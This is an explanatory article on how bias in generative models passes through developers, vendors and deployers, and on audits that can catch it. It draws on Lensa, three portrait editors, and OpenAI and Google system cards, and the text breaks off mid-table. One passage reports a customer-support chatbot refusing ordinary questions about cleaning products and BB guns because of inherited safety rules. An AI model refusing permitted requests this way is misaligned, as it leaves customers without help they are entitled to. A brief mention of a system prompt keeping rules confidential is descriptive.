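# How bias in generative models spreads through the products built on them, and which audits before release can detect it

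## How one model's defaults reach many customers

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text or pictures from a written request, called a prompt. Training a powerful one from scratch is expensive, so most businesses adapt a model that another company has already trained. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) shows these dependencies as a graph, with a node for each dataset or model and an arrow wherever one is used to make another. In one example, a program that reads scanned documents feeds a text extractor, the extracted text feeds a model that predicts how good a candidate is, and the chain ends in a hiring tool. Bias, meaning the systematic favouring of some groups of people over others, can spread from a dataset or model near the start of the graph to everything that depends on it.

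Three kinds of organisation matter most. The developer trains the underlying model. The vendor builds a product on that model and sells it. The deployer, typically an employer or an advertiser, uses the product on people. The use of these terms varies, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that "downstream developer" has no generally accepted definition. One company can hold several roles. For example, OpenAI trains models and runs a store for applications built on them.

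### One request, followed down the chain

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group pays for an online tool that makes job advertisements, hoping to attract more applicants for its medical posts. A staff member types "a doctor greeting a patient". The vendor's software puts those words into a template for a bright, friendly, professional photograph, and the model developer's software may rewrite the prompt again before the model generates a picture. The staff member likes the result, and the hospital group shows it to potential applicants. The doctor in the picture appears to be of a particular sex, age and skin colour, although nobody involved specified any of these.

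That picture is a default output, which is what a model produces when the request leaves a detail open. The request was an underspecified prompt because it did not state the attribute in question. Text models also have to fill in missing details. For example, a short story about a nurse coming home from a night shift will probably need a pronoun, even if the request doesn't specify the nurse's gender. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, uses the assumption that doctors are male and nurses are female as its example of gender bias.

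Whether a prompt is underspecified depends on which attribute one is measuring. "A female doctor" specifies sex but not skin colour. A single picture of a male doctor isn't evidence of a skew, since the picture has to show somebody. A skew appears only over many runs of the same prompt, for example when 95 of 100 pictures show men.

### Where a default comes from

Bias usually starts in the training data, but several later steps can alter it. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) traces these steps for image models. A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers that steer the rest of the process. If its training has tied "doctor" mainly to men, the range of likely pictures has narrowed before the generator starts. The generator, which has learned what pictures of doctors tend to look like, can then exaggerate the pattern.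 If 70 per cent of the doctors in the training set are men (an invented figure), the share of men among generated doctors can be higher. Many image models also work on a compressed form of the picture. The compression favours features that were common in training, so it can lose detail in particular skin tones or facial structures, which the final step cannot restore.

After the main training, a developer or vendor can tune the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Tuning can reduce a skew or introduce one. It also makes a skew harder to trace, because its effects mix with those of the earlier training. Hopkins and colleagues point out that someone who has only the tuned model cannot easily work out which part of the training caused which behaviour.

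The software also places a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user never sees, ahead of every request. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes these instructions as layers. The developer's instructions come first and take precedence, those of the company building the application come next, and the user's request comes last. (The paper calls the middle company the deployer; in the terms above it is usually the vendor.) In the paper's example, the developer tells the model to be a helpful assistant, the application company tells it to provide healthy recipes, and the user asks, "What should I cook?" The user gets a healthy recipe without having asked for one or knowing why, and a hidden instruction about people works in the same way.

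Each party generally sees only its own layer of instructions. Some providers also forbid the model to disclose the instructions. Neumann and colleagues cite a prompt, suggested for customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, that tells the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

Developers and vendors can also use this hidden step to correct a default. Software can detect a neutral profession in a prompt and add "female" or "Latino" at random before the model receives it. This is inexpensive and needs no access to the model's internals. Smith and colleagues call it a superficial patch because it leaves the association inside the model unchanged. A vendor that accesses the same model without the rewriting step still gets the old default.

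The vendor's own template is the last of these layers and probably the easiest to overlook. A template that adds "corporate headshot" to every request can change who appears in the images, even though it names no group, because the model associates those words with some groups more than others.

According to Hopkins and colleagues, a company typically knows the components it uses directly and sometimes the ones behind those, but rarely all the components further upstream. It also cannot always undo what happened upstream. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives the example of a shop that hires a chatbot vendor for customer support. The bot refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the underlying model's safety rules prohibit those subjects. The shop did not choose that default, but its customers are still affected by it. Refusals are easy to notice,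 but a shift in who appears in generated pictures is much less so, and a vendor may never recognise it without disclosure from upstream.

### Harm in how groups appear, harm in who gets what

Neumann and colleagues, like much of the field, distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm concerns how a model portrays a group, for example by showing doctors almost always as men or by leaving some people out. Allocative harm ("allocational" in the UK guidance) concerns who receives jobs, loans, medical care or other resources.

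The bias in the hospital's picture is representational. If the hospital also used a text model to rank applications, and the model ranked women lower, that bias would be allocative. An advertisement that shows only men may also affect who gets hired by discouraging women from applying, but that claim needs separate evidence. The pictures alone, whether skewed or fair-looking, don't establish that anyone lost a job or that the ranking is fair.

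### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

For hiring, the standard arithmetic is short. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who go on to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Raghavan and Kim (2024), writing on the limits of this measure, use the case of a process that selects 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants:

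$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{0.67}{0.90} \approx 0.74$$

This process's ratio is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above it.

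An impact ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. For example, an employer that hires three of five men and two of five women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. The working definition of adverse impact is therefore an impact ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant. However, a ratio above 0.8 can still count if the gap is both statistically and practically significant, so the 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb and does not give employers a safe harbour.

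Its official standing is also weakening. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published in July, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date of January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not repeal the statute's own provisions on disparate impact, which cover practices that fall harder on one group, even unintentionally, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue.

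Testers compare each group's share of a model's pictures with a benchmark distribution, because an image model doesn't choose among applicants and so has no selection rate. The result depends on the benchmark. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures of "a doctor" show women, in a country where 45 per cent of doctors are women. The share of women in the pictures is 20 percentage points below an equal split and 15 points below their share of the profession. Smith and colleagues found that work on image models commonly measures such a gap without deciding in advance how large a gap is acceptable. Testers can use the measurement to rank two models, but they can't pass or fail either one without a threshold.

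### Spread, stacking and feedback

A skew in one model can grow into a larger problem in three different ways, and they call for different tests.

Bias spreads when many customers build products on one model, because each product can inherit the same skew. Suppose ten advertising tools ran on ten separate models whose errors pointed in different directions. Someone who saw advertisements from all ten would see a mixture in which the errors partly cancelled. If all ten tools ran on one model, the errors would no longer cancel, and the same people would lose out each time, even if no single tool's output was worse than before. Separate models may also make similar errors if their developers trained them on much the same data. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. A developer's repair to a shared model can also reach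 all the products built on it, whether or not the repair works as intended.

Stacking happens when a single process has several skewed stages in a row. In an invented example, an employer has four stages: a tool that decides who sees the advertisement, a résumé screener, a scored video interview and a final ranking. Ten thousand people from each of two groups could apply. Each stage passes half of the remaining people in group A and 45 per cent of those in group B.

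| After stage | Group A left | Group B left | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,025 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 911 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 625 | 410 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Each of the four stages has a ratio of 0.9, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but the ratios multiply, so the whole process falls below it at about 0.66.

The example assumes that each stage adds a further 10 per cent disadvantage among the people remaining. Real stages may overlap. If all four applied the same cut-off to the same score, the first would remove everyone the others would have removed, and the overall ratio would stay at 0.9. Multiplying the ratios of separately tested tools can therefore warn of a combined disadvantage, but only records from the whole process can confirm it.

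The EEOC guidelines start with the result of the whole hiring process, which they call the "bottom line". If that result shows adverse impact, the employer should examine each component. Otherwise, the agencies will usually leave the components alone. This works for an employer that keeps records from all four stages. But a vendor that sells only the résumé screener has just that stage's selection-rate ratio of 0.9, and would find nothing wrong using the four-fifths rule alone.

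Feedback occurs when a model's outputs shape what comes later, through people or through data. People who see mostly male doctors in advertisements may come to think of medicine as men's work, then write, photograph and hire accordingly. The route through data is more direct. Hopkins and colleagues describe a company using a language model to write articles, which the model's developer then scrapes from the web to train the next version. Spread and stacking can both occur on the day a product launches, but feedback takes time, so a test of one model on one date cannot measure it.

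### Kinds of audit

A pre-deployment audit is a structured test of a model or product before its release or first use. The main kinds are these:

- In a manual audit, people look through the outputs and count or describe what they see.
- An automated audit gives the counting to another model, which labels large numbers of outputs by, for example, apparent sex or skin tone.
- A benchmark suite is a fixed set of prompts or questions with a fixed scoring method, so that testers can compare one model with another.
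- A paired test submits two inputs identical except for one trait, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the results.
- A selection-rate audit calculates impact ratios from the records of real or trial applicants.
- In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs.

Monitoring, which samples real traffic after release, can find what these tests missed, though by then people are already using the product.

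The same audit can produce different results at different points in the chain. A developer that tests its image model alone will not see the effect of the advertising vendor's template. The vendor can test the template and the model together, but not the hospital's other hiring stages. Neumann and colleagues want auditors to include system prompts in their tests, but an outside auditor could do that fully only if the companies that wrote the prompts shared them.

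## Avatar and portrait tools: from Lensa to the editors of 2026

People who pay for a picture of themselves can see at once when a model has filled in the wrong details, which is how bias in Lensa, the best-known early case, came to light. Prisma Labs added a feature called Magic Avatars to Lensa, its photo-editing app, in late November 2022. Users uploaded 10 to 20 selfies, told the app whether they were "male", "female" or "other", and paid between $3.99 for 50 pictures and $7.99 for 200. The app returned portraits in styles such as "fairy princess" and "astronaut". More than 17 million people downloaded Lensa in the first weeks, according to company figures reported in *‘Magic’ AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm* (O'Brien, 2022).

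Prisma Labs generated Lensa's portraits with Stable Diffusion instead of training its own model. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 for anyone to download. The model had learned from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion images and captions scraped from the web. LAION, its publisher, described the collection as uncurated and warned against using it in finished products. Miltner (2024) notes in *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* that developers largely ignored the warning.

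### What Lensa's users received

Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter of Asian heritage, ordered 100 avatars from Lensa. In MIT Technology Review's *The Viral AI avatar App Lensa Undressed Me—Without My Consent* (2022), she reported that 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. Lensa depicted her male colleagues as astronauts, explorers and inventors. A white female colleague got only a couple of nudes, while a colleague of Chinese heritage got results much like Heikkilä's.

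Heikkilä also told the app that she was male. She wrote in MIT Technology Review that the new pictures showed her clothed and assertive, and that she could recognise herself in them. This was an informal paired test. The gender setting probably switched the app to a different group of prompts, so the difference could have come from Prisma Labs' templates, from what the model associated with the word "woman", or from both. Nobody outside the company could separate the two causes without seeing the prompts.

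Other users complained about the skin and eyes in their avatars. Anna Horn, a Black doctoral student in England, told O'Brien that many of her avatars looked like white women with full lips. In Polygon's *Lensa’s viral AI art creations were bound to hypersexualize users* (2022), Nicole Clark, who is Taiwanese and white, wrote that her "kawaii" pictures looked more East Asian and her "light" and "fantasy" pictures looked whiter. Some of her avatars had blue eyes, although hers are brown. All the styles used the same photographs, so the style templates probably caused some of that variation.

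All of this comes from individual accounts, and people with unremarkable pictures had less reason to speak to a reporter. The accounts show that Lensa produced such pictures, but not how often it did so across millions of users.

### The companies' replies, and who could have tested

Prisma Labs told Polygon that neither it nor Stability AI "could consciously apply any representation biases". Prisma said the data had passed on existing human biases and that "AI is holding a mirror to our society." A spokesperson also said that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders. Stability AI told MIT Technology Review that it had released the original model with a safety filter, which Lensa did not appear to have used. Stability AI had also warned of societal biases and unsafe content when it released the model.

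The mirror argument may explain where the bias came from, but not why Prisma Labs sold the pictures. On 13 December, within weeks of the launch, the company announced that it had adjusted several of the model's settings to make nudes less likely, and had added a second step to blur any that remained. So the company could change the default, but the changes it announced dealt with nudity and not with skin or eye colour.

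Most of the press accepted the company's explanation. Miltner examined 135 English-language articles on Lensa and found that they blamed the biased pictures almost entirely on Stable Diffusion and its training data. In her view, this made the harm look unavoidable.

Before release, Stability AI could have generated a few hundred pictures from plain prompts about women and men. But it could not have tested styles that Prisma Labs had not yet written, and it could not make people keep the safety filter once they had downloaded the model. Prisma Labs was better placed to test because it had the model, the templates and the gender setting together. It could have run the same volunteers' photographs through every style under each gender setting and counted how many of the resulting images were nude.

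Such a test could have been small. Suppose 16 per cent of the pictures for a user like Heikkilä were topless, and that each picture was an independent draw. The chance of seeing none in 20 pictures would have been

$$0.84^{20} \approx 0.03$$

Generating 200 avatars for each of twenty volunteers would have cost about $160 at the app's retail price. Testing for changes in skin colour takes more work, because someone has to compare every avatar with the original photographs.

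The company also had a precedent to learn from. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes Portrait AI, an app that turned selfies into something like 18th-century European paintings. Around May 2020, users noticed that it made people of colour look white. The developers later added an apology to the app's description, explaining that the training portraits were mostly of Europeans, but the problem remained. The Android version had more than a million installs.

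### A controlled audit of three portrait editors

By 2026 the usual tool for this work was a portrait editor, a model that alters a photograph according to a written instruction. Auditing one avoids the argument over benchmark distributions, such as what share of doctors should be women. The auditor can instead check whether a particular woman still looks like herself when the editor puts her in a white coat.

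In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) audited three editors whose models anyone can download: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They chose 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of labelled faces, with one portrait for each combination of seven races, two sexes and six age bands. They wrote 20 instructions, ten asking for an occupation, such as chief executive, surgeon or cleaner, and ten for a sign of vulnerability, such as a wheelchair or a food-aid setting. No instruction mentioned race, skin colour or sex. Running every instruction on every portrait in each editor gave 5,040 edits.

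Two vision-language models, which can read pictures as well as text, graded each edit on scales from 1 to 5. The audit defined two kinds of failure:

- "Soft Erasure" means that the editor returns a picture but has barely made the requested change, or has not made it at all (an edit-success score of 2 or less).
- "Stereotype Replacement" means that the person's apparent race or sex has changed without any request (a score of 3 or more for either, where 3 means an ambiguous change).

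The first kind occurred mostly with one editor, Step1X-Edit, which failed to make the edit in 21.6 per cent of cases, against 6.2 per cent for FLUX.2-dev and 3.0 per cent for Qwen-Image-Edit. In one example, an instruction to show a Black man in his forties with a disability produced a picture nearly identical to the original. A user would notice that, but a successful edit that also alters the person is harder to catch, because the user gets the office or the uniform they asked for.

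Changes of race depended heavily on who was in the source portrait:

| Race of source portrait | Average of the three | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 13.8% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 13.7% | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Black | 12.8% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 11.6% | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
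| East Asian | 5.6% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| White | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Averaged over the three editors, the rate was 14 per cent for Indian sources, narrowly the highest of any group, and 1 per cent for white sources. White sources had the lowest rate in all three editors, but the order of the other groups varied.

Lighter skin was far more common than a change of race. The graders recorded it in 62 to 71 per cent of outputs, depending on the editor. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black source images, 54 per cent for East Asian ones and 44 per cent for white ones. The rate for white faces suggests that the editors brighten faces in general, perhaps because they imitate studio lighting. The gap of about 30 points between white faces and Indian and Black ones is evidence of unequal treatment, although very pale faces have less room to become lighter, which may explain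 part of it.

Seo and colleagues used only 12 portraits per race and ran the editors with fixed random seeds, so a few unusual photographs could change a group's rate. They present the rates as diagnostic, not as estimates for the general population. They also don't name a cause, because they didn't vary the training data or the design of the models.

A supplementary test used 50 sentences about occupations and found that FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit shifted 84 and 86 per cent of outputs towards the stereotypical sex. This is weaker evidence of bias than the percentages suggest, because most of the sentences contain a "he" or "she" that matches the stereotype, as in "The carpenter met with the teacher so that he could fix the cabinets." These pronouns specify the sex, so an editor that draws a man may simply be following the prompt.

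### Describing the face to protect it

The audit's remedy was to tell the editor which features to keep. A vision-language model described seven visible features of the person in the source portrait, including skin tone, nose, lips and hair, without naming a race. This description preceded the editing instruction in the prompt. For one Black woman in her thirties, it began, "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones".

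On FLUX.2-dev, the editor with the most drift, the remedy lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black sources, 1.23 for Indian, 1.08 for Latino, 0.88 for Southeast Asian, 0.79 for Middle Eastern and 0.56 for East Asian. The score fell by only 0.06 for white sources, because there was almost nothing to correct. The remedy also lowered edit success by 0.43 points on average.

The sizes of these drops don't fit the audit's other figures. FLUX.2-dev's race-change score averaged 1.62 before the remedy, and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. The seven reported drops average 0.87. They may cover only edits that had already gone wrong, but Seo and colleagues do not say so. Human raters also saw less change in identity with the remedy, so the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

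Feature descriptions can also introduce their own associations. *TrueSkin* (2025) found that when a prompt for FLUX.1-dev, an earlier model in the same family, mentioned braided hair, the generated skin tended to be darker, even when the prompt specified "pale" skin. The description of the Black woman above mentions micro-braids, so some of the improvement for Black sources could come from a second stereotype counteracting the first.

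If users have to write these descriptions themselves, the extra work falls on the people the editor misrepresents. A vendor could generate the descriptions automatically, though the edits would be somewhat weaker. Seo and colleagues would prefer editors that preserve a person's appearance unless the user asks for a change.

### How far to trust automated graders

The 62 to 71 per cent figure depends on the two grading models. To check them, the researchers hired 30 people online and had three of them rate each of 1,000 pictures. Half of those pictures were ordinary edits without the remedy. On these 500, the average scores were as follows (for skin tone, 3 means no change and higher means lighter):

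| Editor | Skin tone: models | Skin tone: people | Edit success: models | Edit success: people | Race change: models | Race change: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 | 4.63 | 3.86 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 | 3.90 | 2.97 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 | 4.60 | 4.12 | 1.42 | 1.45 |

The models' and people's scores are close on race change but differ widely on skin tone. On skin tone, the models' average is about 0.56 above "no change" and the people's about 0.20, so people saw roughly a third as much lightening. The people's average of about 3.2 would fit one picture in five looking slightly lighter and the rest unchanged, although other mixtures would give the same average. People also saw significant differences between races, in the same general direction as the models' scores. Their ratings therefore support the finding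 of a racial disparity, but not the claim that most edits visibly lighten skin.

Two features of the scoring may have widened the gap. When the two models differed by one point, the audit averaged their scores and rounded up, so a split between "no change" and "slightly lighter" counted as lighter, while a split between "slightly darker" and "no change" counted as unchanged. The grading prompt also stated the race of the person in the source portrait, which could have biased the scores toward a particular change. The audit could easily have checked for these effects by rounding down and by withholding the race.

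The people may have been wrong. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) tested three models and 60 people on real photographs with known skin tones. GPT-5-mini, one of the two graders in the portrait audit, chose the correct band (light, fair or dark) 81 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the average person and 72 per cent for the best. But labelling a real photograph is a different task from judging whether an edited face has become lighter, and the test included no generated pictures.

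Maurya and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini label 2,515 generated portraits of people in various occupations. It put 96 per cent of those from "high income" families in the lighter half of the scale, against 69 per cent of those from "low income" families. If a labeller rates every face slightly too light, both shares are too high, but much of the gap remains. Comparisons between groups are therefore more reliable than absolute rates, provided the labeller makes similar errors for each group. A grader that is given the race of each source may make different errors for different groups.

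How closely models agree with people also varies by attribute. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, found a correlation of 0.84 between human and model ratings for race, gender, profession and age, where 1 would be perfect. For less visible traits it was 0.51 or 0.60, depending on the model. Even in the categories with the higher correlation, a model's rating of a single picture could be far from people's. For a picture of someone driving a golf cart at a resort, people gave an average rating of 4.25 and one model gave 0. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant error, since a grader that scores every picture one point too high still correlates perfectly.

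Race labels may have no firm answer to be checked against. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compared a classifier's labels for 648 images with those of two human annotators. The annotators disagreed with each other over much the same groups as they did with the classifier. An audit that relies on automated labels should at least report human agreement separately for each attribute, and give average scores as well as correlations.

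### Measuring skin colour directly

Skin tone, unlike race, can be measured from the pixels. In *True to Tone*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) did this for virtual humans, the realistic 3D characters of games and films. Their software took the skin colour from a photograph, applied it to a ready-made digital character and rendered the result under chosen lighting. They produced 19,848 pictures from 827 photographed faces, using four ways of extracting the colour, two ways of applying it and three lighting set-ups.

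They compared each picture with its photograph using the individual typology angle, a standard measure from dermatology:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Here $L^*$ is lightness and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow. Angles above 55° indicate the lightest of six skin classes, and angles below −30° indicate the darkest. The median error rose with each darker class, from 12° for the lightest skin to 49° for the darkest. Most of the darker faces came out in a lighter class than they started in.

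Lighting made the largest difference. For the darkest class, the median error was 11° when the software recreated the original photograph's lighting and 54° under a standard frontal light. The extraction method also affected the error, because a program that samples colour from a cheek can't easily distinguish dark skin from lighter skin in shadow. Methods that first estimated the lighting cut the error for the darkest class from about 57° to between 37° and 42°.

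The angle exaggerates some differences. If $L^*$ rises from 45 to 55, the angle changes by 53° when $b^*$ is 10 but only 28° when $b^*$ is 20, so equal errors in degrees may not look equally large. The study also used only one rendering program and no human raters. Still, it found lightening even though no model was generating a person from a prompt. An avatar vendor could therefore replace a biased image model and still lighten dark skin through its lighting.

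Pixel measurements of generated portraits can also mislead, because warm light, soft shadows and makeup can all shift the measured colour without any change in pigment, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) points out. Checking the portrait editors properly would probably take both colour measurements and human raters who don't know what the auditors expect. Seo and colleagues list colour measurement as future work.

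### Tests of commercial products since Lensa

There appears to be no published audit of commercial headshot or avatar products for changes in race or skin tone. The evidence on this question consists of individual complaints. For example, Digital Camera World's *AI photo generators that claim to create professional headshots* describes a case in which Playground AI changed a woman's eyes, hair and skin colour.

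The closest thing to an audit concerns religious dress. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, a letter to the newspaper Dawn, Moazzam (2026) reports uploading photographs of women in hijab to 25 paid headshot and image tools. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results. The counts differ in Practice Source's account of the same work, *AI Headshot Apps Removed Her Hijab*, which reports that Moazzam tested more than 25 tools and that all of them removed the hijab, with mixed results from two. It adds that Moazzam retested tools months later, and that some asked users whether to keep their glasses but none asked about the hijab.

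Either count would make this a very common default across competing products. The cause could be shared models, similar training data or templates based on the same idea of a professional portrait, and the test can't distinguish between these. The test also didn't include hats or turbans for comparison, so it can't show whether the tools remove head coverings in general.

Researchers can audit many consumer apps from outside. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested by hand 155 apps that put one person's face on another's body. They found that 109 could create sexual images of people without their consent, according to Indicator's *most faceswap apps in the apple and google stores*. The audit covered deliberate misuse, not unrequested nudes like those Lensa produced, and did not measure skin tone or race.

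The audit of the three portrait editors tested the models without any vendor's templates or corrections, so it doesn't fill this gap. A product built on FLUX.2-dev could lighten skin either more or less than the model alone. A tester could check by submitting the same 84 portraits to the finished product and comparing the results with the model's.

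## OpenAI's release tests of its image generators

The evidence on Lensa and the portrait editors came from outsiders, after release. A developer can test its own model earlier and with far more pictures. OpenAI published the results of one such test in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) on 25 March 2025, when it launched 4o image generation, the picture generator inside its GPT-4o model. A system card is a developer's public account of a model's risks and the tests it ran.

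### How the test worked

OpenAI wrote two sets of underspecified prompts. One set asked for a single person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and the other for a group, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times, and an automated process sorted the people in the pictures by apparent gender, race and skin tone. OpenAI did the same with DALL·E 3, its previous generator, and reported three figures for each attribute:

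- The class shares are the percentages of all the people pictured who fall into each class, such as men and women.
- The frequency of varied outputs is the share of prompts whose 20 pictures show more than one class. Nineteen men and one woman count as varied, but 20 men do not.
- Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, describes how evenly the pictures are spread over the classes. It is 0 if they all fall into one class and 1 if every class is equally common.

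With $k$ classes and a share $p_i$ in each, the standard formula for entropy, scaled to a maximum of 1, is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For gender, $k$ is 2, so the fraction in front equals 1. Ten men and ten women give an entropy of 1, fifteen and five give 0.81, and nineteen and one give 0.29.

These are the results for prompts that asked for one person:

| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
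|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts with varied gender | 35% | 46% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts with varied race | 52% | 85% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Skin-tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 |

OpenAI concluded that 4o was less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics, while acknowledging that the pictures still favoured men. The varied-output and entropy figures all support that conclusion. But the East Asian share fell from 7 to 2 per cent, and both models' shares of Southeast Asian people and of people with very dark skin rounded to 0 per cent. Entropy can rise even when one group's share falls, because the formula treats all classes alike.

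### What the totals hide

The gender figures for 4o look inconsistent at first. If all the single-person pictures went into one pool, 79 per cent of them men, the entropy would be

$$-(0.79\log_2 0.79 + 0.21\log_2 0.21) \approx 0.27 + 0.47 = 0.74$$

OpenAI reported 0.27, which matches the first term only by coincidence. DALL·E 3 has the same gap, with 0.58 for the pool and 0.17 reported.

OpenAI probably calculated the entropy separately for each prompt and then averaged the results, though it does not explain the calculation. If so, the pictures for a typical prompt are much more uniform than the 79/21 total implies.

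The varied-output figure points the same way and does not depend on how OpenAI calculated entropy. For 4o, 46 per cent of the single-person prompts gave more than one gender, so the other 54 per cent gave the same gender 20 times out of 20. If every prompt had a 79 per cent chance of producing a man each time, an unbroken run of men would be rare:

$$0.79^{20} \approx 0.009$$

That is fewer than one prompt in 100. So the prompts must differ a great deal from one another.

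Some prompts must have produced mostly women. In a two-way split, the entropy is always at least twice the share of the rarer gender. If the entropy of 0.27 is an average over prompts, the rarer gender made up at most 13.5 per cent of the pictures for an average prompt. But women made up 21 per cent of all the pictures, so they can't have been the rarer gender for every prompt. OpenAI published no breakdown by prompt, so outsiders can't tell which prompts produced women. Occupational stereotypes could explain the pattern, but so could other causes.

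An audit that looked only at the totals would miss this. If a model drew only men for 50 occupations and only women for another 50, its total would be 50/50, yet a hospital group that requested a hundred pictures of "a doctor" could get a hundred men. The customers of a specialised product may use only a handful of prompts, so the developer's total is a poor guide to what they will see. A table of results for each prompt would be more useful to them.

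A weakness of the varied-output measure is that it depends on the number of pictures. If a prompt produces a woman 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one woman is about 64 per cent in 20 pictures and over 99 per cent in 100. OpenAI notes that running the model more often improves the score. Two developers could therefore compare their scores only if they used the same prompts and the same number of runs. OpenAI gave a few examples of its prompts but did not publish the full list or say how many there were.

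### What developers have published since

In March 2025 OpenAI said it would track its progress on gender by measuring entropy and the frequency of varied outputs. The public documents for its next three releases contain no figures for either measure.

The first of these was GPT Image 1.5, in December 2025. The launch post, OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), covers editing, text rendering and price, and has no safety or demographic results. OpenAI may not have published a separate system card, since the card for the next version links to this post when it mentions 1.5. OpenAI also said in the post that companies making creative tools, e-commerce products and marketing software were already using the model, so its defaults were already reaching those companies' customers.

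OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, covers a different question, whether the system blocks pictures that break OpenAI's rules, for example on violence or sexual content. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce such pictures. In the standard mode, 685 of the 3,112 pictures generated broke the rules. The safety filters caught 658 of these and missed 27, so in 99.1 per cent of the attempts no rule-breaking picture got through.

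OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) repeats this kind of test for two new models. The models would have shown an unsafe picture in 1.09 and 1.41 per cent of attempts, compared with 1.64 per cent for version 2.0. OpenAI broke the results down into nine policy areas and found none of these differences statistically significant.

These tests cannot reveal a skewed default, because pictures of male doctors break no rule, however many the model produces. For version 2.5, OpenAI ran one fixed set of prompts on the old and new models and tested whether the differences could be due to chance. It could easily do the same with the prompts "a doctor" and "a happy person" to look for skewed defaults.

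OpenAI may well have run such tests without sharing the results, but then vendors can't use them to decide whether to move their products from one version to the next.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) have a similar gap. Neither gives figures on the demographics of the people shown when the prompt doesn't specify them. Both contain long tables of human ratings for picture quality and editing, list the kinds of harmful content Google tries to prevent, including hate speech and harassment, and describe the types of safety evaluation it ran. The limitations they list include blurry small text and confusion between left and right, but not demographic skew. The card for 3.1 Flash-Lite Image refers readers to the underlying text model's card for more on ethics and safety. Google's newest image model, Nano Banana 2.1, has its own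 card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on 6 October 2026.

### Four ways of asking for a person

Outside researchers have done some of the missing testing. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri of the University of Bologna tested GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in late January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each model, producing 3,200 pictures, and used face-analysis software to label apparent gender and race.

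Most people would treat the four prompts as interchangeable. The models did not produce interchangeable results (the entropies here follow from the published shares):

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5: men | Entropy | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: men | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
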